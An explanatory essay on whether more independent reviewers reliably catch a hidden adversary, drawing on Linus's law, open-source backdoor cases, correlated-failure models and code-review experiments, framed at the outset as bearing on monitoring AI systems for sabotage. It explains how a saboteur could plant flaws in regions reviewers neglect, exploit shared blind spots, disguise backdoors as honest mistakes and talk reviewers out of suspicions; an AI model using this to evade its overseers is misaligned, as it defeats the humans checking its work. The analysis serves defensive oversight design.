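# Does adding more independent reviewers reliably catch a capable hidden adversary?

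## What is the many-eyes claim, and why is a hidden adversary a harder test?

The many-eyes claim comes from software development and holds that if enough people examine a program, somebody will quickly find every flaw in it. Programmers also call it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system in the early 1990s and let volunteers around the world test and change it. The claim is based on experience with ordinary mistakes. It is less clear that it holds against a hidden adversary, a person or AI system that inserts harm on purpose and tries to make it look harmless or accidental. People who watch AI systems for sabotage (deliberate damage to work by whoever was trusted to do it) face the same uncertainty.

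### Raymond's law

The programmer Eric Raymond stated the claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay he first presented that May at the Linux Kongress, a developers' conference. The essay contrasts two ways of building software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in seclusion and releases a program only when it seems finished. In the "bazaar", developers publish early versions constantly and take help from almost anyone. Raymond had believed that something as large as an operating system needed the cathedral approach, and he was shocked that Linux, the part-time work of several thousand people, did so well without it.

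The short version of the law is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A bug is an error in a program, and a shallow one is easy to find and fix. Raymond also gave a more careful formal version in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of the same essay. With a large enough group of co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." This version weakens "all" to "almost every", and it doesn't mention reading code. A 2006 Microsoft blog post, written from a competitor's standpoint, pointed out that the crowd also includes people who only run a program and report what goes wrong. Their help is valuable when a fault crashes the machine, but they have nothing to report if a planted flaw leaves the program running normally.

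Raymond first wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that both steps tend to happen quickly. With a hidden adversary, finding the problem is nearly all of the difficulty.

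Raymond argued that a crowd is good at finding bugs because its members vary. Each newcomer uses the program differently and brings slightly different mental tools, which raises the chance that somebody's tools fit the problem. He likened this to the finding that the average opinion of many observers is more reliable than that of one observer picked at random. The comparison is loose, because finding a bug takes one person who succeeds and involves no averaging, but he was right to stress variety. His evidence was weaker. He argued that if the many-eyes claim were false, a system as complex as Linux should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is a fair argument about bugs that bring systems down, but it doesn't apply to flaws that cause no trouble until someone exploits them.

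### How review works

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A computer translates that code into a form it can run, which is hard for people to read. An open-source project publishes its source code and lets anyone inspect, change and redistribute it.

Someone who wants to change such a project today typically sends a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before it goes in. Checking the proposal for problems is called code review, and a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes, makes the decision. Users, hired auditors and automated tools can also review code that is already in place. Here, "reviewer" means any person or tool that examines work to find problems.

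Security reviewers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make software do what its owners forbid. Most vulnerabilities are accidents, but a backdoor is a way into a system, or a harmful function, that someone planted deliberately. Some organisations get more people to look for flaws by running a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting them. The programmer Jeff Atwood wrote in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* that bounties usually pay per bug, with more money for more serious bugs.

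### People who could look and people who do

Early objections to Raymond were mostly about how many people would actually review the code. Publishing code lets anyone review it, but anecdotes suggested that few people did.

John Viega, a security researcher, supplied the best of them from personal experience. He wrote Mailman, an open-source program for running mailing lists, before he had learned much about security. As he recounted in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* in 2000, the program contained a handful of glaring security holes for three years. Anyone with a little security knowledge could have found them in seconds with a standard text-search command. People downloaded and installed Mailman thousands of times in that period, but nobody reported the holes, and Viega eventually noticed them himself. He concluded that the users had all assumed somebody else had done the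 checking.

Elias Levy, who moderated a leading security mailing list, described a similar case in an article that Linux Today excerpted as *Wide Open Source*. The company Trusted Information Systems had given customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall, expecting them to check it, but very few sent anything back. "Nobody, it seems, is reading the source," Levy wrote. This case is weaker than it looks because, as Wheeler pointed out in *Open Source Security*, Gauntlet was not open source at the time, and people have little reason to do unpaid work on a product whose owner keeps most of the rights. Mailman was fully open source, so these objections don't apply to it.

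Part of the explanation is the amount of code. Garfinkel (1999), in *The Danger of Trojan Horses*, put one version of SSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, at 106,387 lines and knew of no system administrator who had read them all. People also read some parts of the code more than others. According to Viega, they open the source when they want to change something, so they look at the part they want to change and focus on the new feature. Tangled code or an unfamiliar programming language puts them off altogether. Atwood added that understanding someone else's code is harder than writing your own, and that only a tiny fraction of programmers are trained to audit it for security. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who had raised the problem in 1999, wrote in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) that making code available for evaluation does not mean anyone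 has evaluated it.

Even people who do read the code can miss its flaws. Garfinkel (1999), in *Fiascos*, gives the example of fingerd, a small program that let people look up information about users on other machines. Hundreds of institutions had its source code, and dozens had modified it. It contained a type of error that programmers already understood, but no one reported it before a worm used it to spread across the early internet. The software engineer Robert Glass later put the useful number of reviewers at only two to four, which would mean that adding more makes little difference.

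These objections are to the inference from "anyone can look" to "someone will find it", not to publishing code. Viega thought that the security advantages of published code far outweighed what attackers gain from it. In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) granted that publishing code does not guarantee that even one qualified person will read it, but still concluded that openness makes software safer in the long run.

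### When someone puts the flaw there on purpose

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) documented 50 real security flaws and classified them along three dimensions, including how each flaw got into the system. They separated inadvertent flaws from intentional ones. According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, they then divided the intentional flaws into malicious insertions and unintended results of deliberate design choices.

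Methods that work against accidents can fail against an opponent. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, contrasts ordinary engineering, which deals with "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with security engineering, which deals with a machine whose answers are wrong in subtle and malicious ways at the worst possible moment. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of two to five messages by which computers establish who they are talking to. Even protocols this short can hide serious flaws. One well-known three-message protocol from the early 1980s contained an honest mistake that went unnoticed for more than a decade, until a researcher saw that a dishonest participant could use it to impersonate the other party. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, argues that a security engineer has to work out how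 something can be made to fail, which is a different habit of mind from making it work.

When the opponent also writes the flaw, three things change.

An adversary chooses where to put a flaw, whereas an accidental bug lies wherever the programmer made a mistake, which may well be in code that many people read. In an open project, the adversary can also watch the reviewers at work and learn which parts they read closely and which they only glance at. Hoepman and Jacobs noted that an attacker needs just one vulnerability, while the defender has to deal with all of them.

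An adversary can also prepare an innocent explanation. Schneier (2013), in *Defending Against Crypto Backdoors*, listed the qualities that an intelligence agency would want in a backdoor. It should be small and resemble normal working code, few people should know about it, and anyone who finds it should take it for a mistake. Schneier then reviewed a number of notorious past flaws. He concluded that some were probably honest errors and at least one was almost certainly deliberate, but for others he wrote "we don't know". A reviewer can therefore find a flaw without realizing that someone planted it. The project fixes it as a mistake, and the person responsible keeps their standing and can try again. The public record of accidental vulnerabilities may also include some that were deliberate.

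Lastly, unlike a bug, an adversary can manipulate the reviewers. They can reassure doubters, hurry a tired maintainer or spend months doing useful work. Hoepman and Jacobs warned of attackers who pose as trustworthy contributors. The xz backdoor, which an engineer discovered in 2024, came from someone who had become a maintainer of the project.

Raymond, by contrast, thought deliberate flaws were the easier case. *Microsoft -- Designed for Insecurity* (Raymond, 2000) responded to news of a backdoor, apparently four years old, in Microsoft's FrontPage web server software. Raymond wrote that backdoors "stand out like a sore thumb" in readable source code. One in the open-source web server Apache would be unlikely to last four days, and nobody would bother trying, because anyone competent enough to try knows this. Two days later, in *Designed for Insecurity — reprised* (Raymond, 2000), he acknowledged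 that one of the people behind the FrontPage report had withdrawn it, but he kept to his general argument.

Some evidence supported that confidence. In January 1999 an intruder replaced the published code of a security tool called TCP wrappers with a version containing a backdoor. By Garfinkel's account, it was discovered within a day, after 52 sites had downloaded it. Viega was unimpressed because the added code was glaringly out of place. He thought well-made backdoors look like ordinary bugs. The evidence from the database program InterBase is more mixed. Its owner, Borland, put in a backdoor between 1992 and 1994 and kept the source closed, and the backdoor stayed there for at least six years. Borland published the code in July 2000, and volunteers found the backdoor that December. Wheeler rightly counted this as a success for openness, but finding the backdoor took about five months,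 even though a routine inspection of the source code would have revealed it.

Bruce Perens, another prominent open-source developer, was worried before any of this happened. In *The Trojan Horse*, he asked, "Are we sure we're reading every line" of every utility, game and application? The quick discoveries don't settle this question, because a list of known cases can't include a backdoor that nobody has found.

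### Four conditions

Wheeler named three requirements for openness to improve security. People must actually review the code, at least some of them must know what insecure code looks like, and someone must fix the problems and get the fixes to users. A hidden adversary calls for a slightly different list, with an addition about how the reviewers relate to one another:

- Someone examines the place where the flaw is.
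- That person can recognise it as a problem.
- The reviewers do not all miss the same things.
- The people with authority over the work heed the warning.

Adding reviewers helps most obviously with the first condition, but only if the new reviewers open files that the others haven't.

Detection probability is the chance that a reviewer who examines a given flaw recognizes it. It can be low even for specialists. The file-transfer program wu-ftpd had fewer than 8,000 lines, and both hackers and professional auditors had gone over it many times. Viega described how an automated tool flagged one spot as possibly dangerous. Researchers studied the code for a couple of days and decided that no attacker could exploit it. More than a year later, an expert audit proved them wrong.

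The variety Raymond describes matters for the third condition. Reviewers' misses are independent when one person overlooking a flaw doesn't make the next person more likely to overlook it. Their misses are correlated when different people tend to overlook the same flaws, perhaps because they share training or tools, or because each trusts the others to have checked. Mailman's users are a clear example of this shared trust. An adversary who knows what kinds of flaws a whole community tends to overlook can aim for those.

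Finding a flaw often doesn't lead to a prompt fix. After Viega found the holes in Mailman, the fixes took many months because security was not the developers' most pressing concern. Wheeler reported that developers of the operating system OpenBSD reviewed code very carefully but did not always pass their findings back to the original authors, so a flaw could be removed from one system and survive in another. Those delays involved no ill will, but when a project includes an adversary, the person who explains a warning away may be the one who planted the flaw.

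### What "reliably" means

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 100 places where a flaw could sit, and that its reviewers would catch any flaw in 95 of them and none in the other five. If accidental flaws are spread evenly across the program, the reviewers catch 95 per cent of them. An adversary who knows the five neglected places can plant a flaw in one of them and escape detection every time. An adversary with only a rough idea of where they are succeeds less often, but still much more often than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

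The test of reviewers against a hidden adversary is how often they would catch the best-hidden flaw the adversary could produce. Their average catch rate across all flaws can be a poor guide to this. Most of the available data are about accidental flaws, so they will tend to make reviewers look better at catching an adversary than they are.

The standard should also include speed and false alarms, which are reports of a problem where there is none. Raymond's formal version of his law said that problems would come to light quickly, and someone can use a backdoor during its dwell time, the period between its planting and its discovery. False alarms matter because a maintainer could keep out every backdoor by rejecting every pull request, but that would also block the legitimate changes the project needs.

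A lower catch rate may still be useful, because some adversaries fear exposure. Schneier thought that raising the risk of discovery "might be good enough" against a risk-averse opponent, and Raymond's remark that nobody would bother to attack Apache rests on the same idea. But deterrence depends on the adversary having something to lose, so it does little against someone who works under a disposable name, or whose planted flaw would pass for an honest mistake if a reviewer found it.

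## How much should each extra reviewer add?

A short formula gives the value of extra reviewers, provided that they all have the same chance of noticing a flaw and their misses are independent. Call the detection probability p. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. Two reviewers both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them catches it is therefore:

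1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.30, five reviewers catch 83 per cent of flaws and ten catch 97 per cent. Each reviewer adds less than the one before, because a new reviewer only helps when all the earlier ones have missed the flaw. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second adds 21 and the tenth adds just over one. This still supports the many-eyes claim, because as long as p is above zero, enough reviewers will bring the share of flaws caught as close to 100 per cent as anyone wants.

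Usability researchers, who watch people use software to find out what confuses them, plan their studies with the same kind of curve. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that the curve fitted the results of 11 studies well. But it describes an average team, and a particular team can do much worse. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), researchers tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99 per cent of the problems and others only 55 per cent. With groups of ten, the worst result rose to 80 per cent. These results show how much luck matters when nobody has deliberately hidden the flaws.

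### Flaws of unequal difficulty

The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. Real flaws vary in difficulty, as they did in a review of Pvote, a small program for voting machines. Suppose that half of all flaws have a detection probability of 0.58 and the other half have one of 0.02. The average is still 0.30, but ten reviewers catch only 59 per cent of flaws instead of the 97 per cent the formula predicts. They find nearly all the easy ones and 18 per cent of the hard ones. Going from five reviewers to ten raises the total by only five percentage points.

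An adversary who can tell hard flaws from easy ones will always plant a hard one, and ten reviewers will catch it 18 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 149 reviewers, compared with nine if p, each reviewer's chance of catching the flaw, were 0.30. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent detection takes about 3/p reviewers, so an adversary who halves p doubles the number needed. At p = 0.001 it takes about 3,000 reviewers, and at p = 0 no number is enough.

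Unequal difficulty always lowers the overall catch rate because extra reviewers bring diminishing returns, so the small gains on easy flaws can't make up for the large losses on hard ones. Ten reviewers catch 97 per cent of flaws when p = 0.30. Making a flaw easier to find can raise that rate by at most three points, while making it harder, with p = 0.02, lowers it by 79 points.

Each miss makes it more likely that the flaw is hard, so the next reviewer is less likely to catch it. Before anyone looks, a flaw is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the first reviewer misses it, the chance that it is hard rises to 70 per cent, and the second reviewer's chance of catching it falls from 30 to 19 per cent. After five misses, the sixth reviewer's chance is below 3 per cent. The reviewers' misses are correlated because they are all looking at the same flaw, even if they have never talked to each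 other or trained together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for a related problem. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts. Engineers hoped that if the teams worked separately, their programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(x) as the proportion of possible programmers whose programs would go wrong on an input x. On any given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

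chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much θ differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice assuming independence always overstates the benefit of a second program. The same equation applies to reviewers if θ is the chance of missing a given flaw. If reviewers were independent, two of them would both miss 49 per cent of the invented flaws above. They actually both miss 57 per cent, and the difference of 8 percentage points is the variance.

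Using very good programs doesn't solve the problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, with a pattern of difficulty they thought reasonable. Taking the majority output of five programs cut failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

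### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. The best-known experimental test of independence appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They compared 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, had written separately. All the students worked from the same specification, for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference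 program that had already been tested several million times.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, we would expect two or more to fail together on only about 126 inputs, given each program's failure rate.

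The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching is not an obvious explanation. Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways when one of them is the corner of an angle. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, a flaw that has survived several checks is more likely than average to survive the next.

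Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a prominent supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They called the student programmers' process casual and argued that more rigorous methods would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted was identical.

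In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because programs can fail together for different reasons. Many of their own programs had, sometimes because of mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. Their programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that had reached the same conclusion and had one of the critics on its team.

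Knight and Leveson had the better argument on independence, since their critics offered no statistical test in its favour. How strongly faults would correlate elsewhere is harder to know. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and most of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with the technique again because language models have made extra versions cheap, though AI models can share errors too.

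Extra programs reduced the average failure rate in the experiment, from seven failures in 10,000 inputs for a single program to about 0.4 for a majority vote among three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, considered this a positive result that people often overlook when they cite the experiment. They added that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

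### Reviewers who use different methods

If reviewers overlook the same flaws because they all work in the same way, it makes sense to add people who work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover this. They gave each method, A and B, its own measure of difficulty:

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance

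The covariance is positive if what is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. If what is hard for one tends to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than independence predicts.

A second group of reviewers might have the opposite strengths to those in the earlier example, catching the hard flaws with probability 0.58 and the easy ones with probability 0.02. Two reviewers from the same group would catch 43 per cent of flaws, compared with 51 per cent if their misses were independent. One reviewer from each group would catch 59 per cent. Five from each group would catch 99 per cent, while ten from a single group would catch 59 per cent.

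Real methods are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, but an experiment with reviewers found a weaker version of the effect. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from computer science students who looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight faults, modelled on mistakes that researchers had seen at signalling contractors. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the program by running it. Fifteen per cent of the readers missed one fault, compared with 94 per cent of the testers. For another fault, the figures were 81 per cent of the readers and 28 per cent of the testers.

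The researchers used these miss rates to calculate how many faults different pairs would leave behind. In one program, two readers would miss 25 per cent and two testers 33 per cent, but a reader and a tester would miss only 18 per cent, less than the 22 per cent expected if their misses were independent. In the other program, the mixed pair was again the best, but it would miss 20 per cent, slightly more than the 19 per cent expected. The mixed pairs did best even though testers were worse than readers on average. However, adding a very weak second method can be worse than repeating a good one.

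The same data give a rough estimate of how often a fault would escape if an adversary chose whichever of the 16 each pair of reviewers was most likely to miss. The chosen fault would escape two readers 66 per cent of the time, two testers 89 per cent, and one of each 41 per cent. Mixing methods therefore helped more in the worst case than on average, because the faults hardest for one group were easier for the other.

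A real adversary, though, could choose from far more than 16 faults and look for one that both readers and testers tend to miss. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. Using different methods leaves an adversary with fewer faults that reviewers are likely to miss, but the model can't show how many remain.

### False alarms and voting

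Every extra reviewer also adds false alarms. Suppose that each of ten reviewers wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean changes, independently of the others. The chance that at least one flags a given clean change is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Reducing this to 5 per cent would require each reviewer to wrongly flag only about 0.5 per cent of clean changes, and reviewers that reluctant to raise an alarm will probably report fewer real flaws as well. If the reviewers tend to suspect the same odd-looking changes, the chance will be lower than 40 per cent, for the same reason that correlated misses lower the catch rate.

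A project can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one reviewer to object. The table shows the effect for ten reviewers who each wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean changes. A flaw counts as caught if the required number of reviewers notice the flaw itself.

| Objections needed to stop a change | Clean changes stopped | Flaws caught, p = 0.30 | Flaws caught, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% | 18% |
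| Two | 9% | 85% | 2% |
| Six (a majority) | under 0.001% | 5% | under 0.001% |

Majority voting almost eliminates false alarms, but it is bad at catching hidden flaws. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching a flaw (p = 0.30), a majority vote of ten reviewers catches far fewer flaws than one reviewer working alone. Requiring two objections is a reasonable compromise for ordinary flaws, but it misses nearly all the hard ones.

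This may seem to conflict with the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 and which people often cite in favour of group decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority is then more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 100 per cent. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, larger groups do worse, and those figures become 25 and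 2 per cent.

Reviewers can be right about most changes and still miss most of the flawed ones. If one change in 1,000 contains a backdoor, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never catches a backdoor. If each independent reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of catching a flaw (p = 0.30), adding reviewers to a majority vote makes the group more likely to approve the flawed change.

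The independence condition is also a problem. Secret voting stops people from copying each other, but they may still rely on the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma in which looking only at cases with the same evidence can make the votes independent, but most voters will be wrong in some of those cases, such as a trial where witnesses seem honest but are lying. A hidden adversary tries to create cases like that. Eckhardt and Lee found the same danger in N-version programming. If most programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it. In one of their hypothetical cases, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added.

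However, reviewers don't have to settle disagreements by voting. A reviewer who has found a flaw can often demonstrate it, and one working demonstration should outweigh nine approvals. A project can investigate every alarm without rejecting every flagged change. The main drawback is the investigators' time, which can be substantial. If ten out of 10,000 changes contain a hard flaw, the ten reviewers in the table will flag about 4,000 clean changes and notice about two of the ten flaws. The investigators then have to recognise those two as real. The researchers who spent days on a correct warning about wu-ftpd failed to recognise that it was correct.

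## What happens when several people review the same code in an experiment?

The formula needs a realistic value for p, the chance that one reviewer who examines a flaw notices it. Researchers can measure p by giving many people the same code with known flaws and recording which flaws each person finds. They can also compare single reviewers with groups to see how much extra reviewers help in practice. Most of these experiments used ordinary kinds of mistakes, some of which the researchers inserted. Two others, both about voting machines, used flaws planted to imitate sabotage.

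### What one reviewer catches

Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, so choosing the most senior reviewers isn't enough to solve the problem. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cited the experiment as a sign that manual review is not very effective at finding vulnerabilities.

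The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. They may have found more real ones partly because they were more willing to report a suspicion. If so, a project that recruits them also gets more false alarms, and someone has to check every report.

Braz and colleagues ran their own experiment with a single, simpler flaw. They recruited 146 people, of whom 105 reported at least three years of professional programming. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The code failed to check information from its users, a mistake that reviewers can catch without much security expertise. At first, the participants did not know that the study was about vulnerabilities. After they had reviewed the code once, the researchers told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them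 look again. Many of those who had missed it at first then found it, but 60 people, or 41 per cent, missed it both times.

Each participant saw one of two versions of the flaw. In one, the missing check exposed the program to a famous textbook attack, and the telltale pattern was visible in the code. In the other, a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. The same kind of fix works for both, but reviewers were much more likely to notice the textbook version. This is a plausible source of correlated misses. Programmers learn from similar textbooks, so a flaw unlike any in them will tend to get past many reviewers at once.

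The improvement after the warning suggests that some people could have found the flaw at first but weren't thinking about security. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 participants, most of whom reviewed code every day. The code contained two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information, and a cryptographic method that experts no longer recommend. One group received no special instructions, and a second was asked to look for security problems. A third group received the same request plus a general checklist, and a fourth received the request plus a short checklist that the researchers had written for this particular change and its flaws.

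Simply asking reviewers to pay attention to security multiplied their odds of detecting the vulnerabilities by eight, according to a logistic regression. An increase of that size would raise a 10 per cent chance of detection to about 47 per cent, not 80 per cent. If misses were independent, it would take six reviewers with a 10 per cent chance each to match one with a 47 per cent chance.

Neither checklist made a significant further difference, although one of them pointed towards the flaws in the code. *Less is More* reports that, across all four groups, 37 per cent of participants found the revealing error message and 53 per cent found the weak cryptography. Roughly half the reviewers or more therefore missed each flaw, even though three of the four groups were looking for security problems.

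Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a similar effect when people write code. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 40 computer science students to program a system that stores passwords. None of the students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of those told to make the system secure achieved at least some security.

In everyday work, reviewers are probably closer to the group that received no instructions. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on during code review. A project could therefore gain a lot by clearly asking its current reviewers to look for security flaws before it seeks new reviewers. But the 60 people who missed a flaw after a direct warning show that a request can direct reviewers'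 attention without giving them the knowledge they lack.

### How much a group adds

Software companies used groups of reviewers long before the many-eyes claim. In the 1970s Michael Fagan developed a formal procedure at IBM in which a team inspects code together, to catch errors that a single reviewer would miss. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), individuals typically catch fewer than half of the errors in real code inspections, and having several inspectors raises the rate substantially.

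The same work reports an experiment by Panko that can be used to check the formula. People looked for errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in teams of three, which pooled their results and searched for more. Individuals caught 63 per cent of the errors on average, and the teams caught 83 per cent. If the three people's misses had been independent, a team would have caught 95 per cent by pooling alone. The teams missed more than three times as many errors as expected if misses were independent (17 per cent instead of 5), even though they had also searched again as a group.

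Other researchers have used several whole teams. In *N-Fold Inspection* (1990), Martin and Tsai proposed having several separate teams inspect the same requirements document, which sets out what a program is supposed to do. Their pilot study suggested that this was a cost-effective way to find faults and might suit systems where a failure would be very serious. Schneider, Tsai and Martin tested this further in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), giving nine independent teams a document into which the researchers had inserted a known number of faults. The experiment confirmed that a single inspection finds few of the faults and that repeating it with other teams helps. It also produced data on how much teams vary and which classes of fault are harder to find.

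In published figures for this method, one team of three inspectors found 35 per cent of the defects, and nine teams, or 27 people, found 78 per cent between them. This is good evidence that extra reviewers help. But if each team had an independent 35 per cent chance of finding any given defect, the nine teams should have found 98 per cent.

A shortfall like this would occur if some defects were harder to find than others. The figures would fit if each team had no chance of finding about a fifth of the defects and about a 45 per cent chance of finding each of the others. Other mixtures would also fit, including one in which a tenth or twentieth team would have found slightly more. Finding 78 per cent of accidental defects may be a good result for the money, but an adversary would want to plant a defect like the 22 per cent that the teams missed.

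### Are two to four reviewers enough?

Robert Glass's limit of two to four useful reviewers seems hard to reconcile with those nine teams. The best experimental support for his limit comes from a commercial project. For *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues spent 18 months at Lucent Technologies while developers there wrote a compiler. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and one or two teams to each piece of code. They studied 88 inspections, which covered about 300 lines each on average.

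Pairs found more flaws than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two separate pairs did no better than one pair or a team of four.

This result is puzzling because the reviewers rarely found the same flaws. In the typical inspection, no two people had found the same flaw before the team met. If four people each find different flaws, they should find about twice as many as two people.

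Porter and colleagues suspected that the meetings were partly to blame. Reviewers first read the code alone and then met to decide which of their concerns were real. Teams of four rejected a larger share of these concerns than pairs did, and the researchers thought some of the rejected concerns might have been correct. Larger teams also found no more new flaws during the meeting than smaller teams did.

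Meetings can't be the whole explanation, though, because two pairs that met separately still did no better than one pair. Chance may have played a part. Only 13 inspections used a team of four. The researchers also didn't know how many flaws each piece of code contained, so they had to compare the number found per thousand lines, and a team that happened to receive cleaner code would look less effective. They had calculated beforehand that small samples would reveal a difference, but the calculation depended on how much the pieces of code varied. The experiment is fair evidence that doubling a team from two to four doesn't reliably double the number of flaws found, but weaker evidence that the extra two people add nothing.

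The rejected concerns are worth taking seriously when there is a hidden adversary. Only 13 per cent of the issues that reviewers noted before the meetings were real defects, and most of the others were false alarms or matters of style. The meetings rejected only about a quarter of the issues, but people used to seeing so few real defects may well dismiss a correct concern, particularly if the author has a good explanation. A large meeting also has more colleagues who can talk a reviewer out of a suspicion.

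Glass's range makes more sense as advice about efficiency. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) describes a simulation of a software project with inspection teams of one to ten people. Two to four inspectors, the same range as Glass's, gave the best results for total effort and time. However, the number of defects found kept rising with team size, by smaller and smaller amounts, and levelled off only after about seven inspectors. A simulation can't show how real people would perform, but this one shows how two to four reviewers could be the most efficient choice even if a larger team would find more defects.

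The most economical number of reviewers depends on what happens to the flaws they miss. A company can let some ordinary mistakes through because later testing will probably reveal many of them. If a defect would be very expensive to fix later, a larger team makes sense. For this reason, researchers who studied inspections of software designs found no single best team size, and they thought the usual advice to use only two people was far from optimal. A planted flaw is an extreme case because the adversary will try to hide it from later tests. A team sized for ordinary mistakes will therefore be too small.

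### Hack-a-Vote

In the voting-machine experiments, the people who planted flaws wanted reviewers to miss them, so these experiments are the closest tests of the many-eyes claim against an adversary. Hack-a-Vote, a Rice University project described in 2004, used a demonstration voting program of about 2,000 lines. Students in a graduate computer security course worked in pairs. Each pair played developers paid to rig an election and had two weeks to make malicious changes without getting caught. Some changes altered the vote count. Others let people vote without permission, revealed how individuals had voted, or disabled machines.

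The students then switched roles. Each pair had a week to audit the systems of two other pairs, so two pairs examined each system. They could not compare the altered code with the original, but they knew the original well because they had worked on it.

Between them, the two pairs of reviewers found all but one of the malicious changes. The one they missed could disrupt a voting terminal. The second pair was clearly useful, because about a third of the changes escaped at least one pair.

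These figures also allow a rough check of whether the pairs tended to miss the same changes. If their misses were independent, each pair would need about an 82 per cent chance of finding a given change for both to find the same two-thirds. Both pairs would then miss about 3 per cent of the changes. The one change that both missed is consistent with that rate, so the results show no obvious sign of correlation. However, the class was too small to rule out correlation, especially a modest one.

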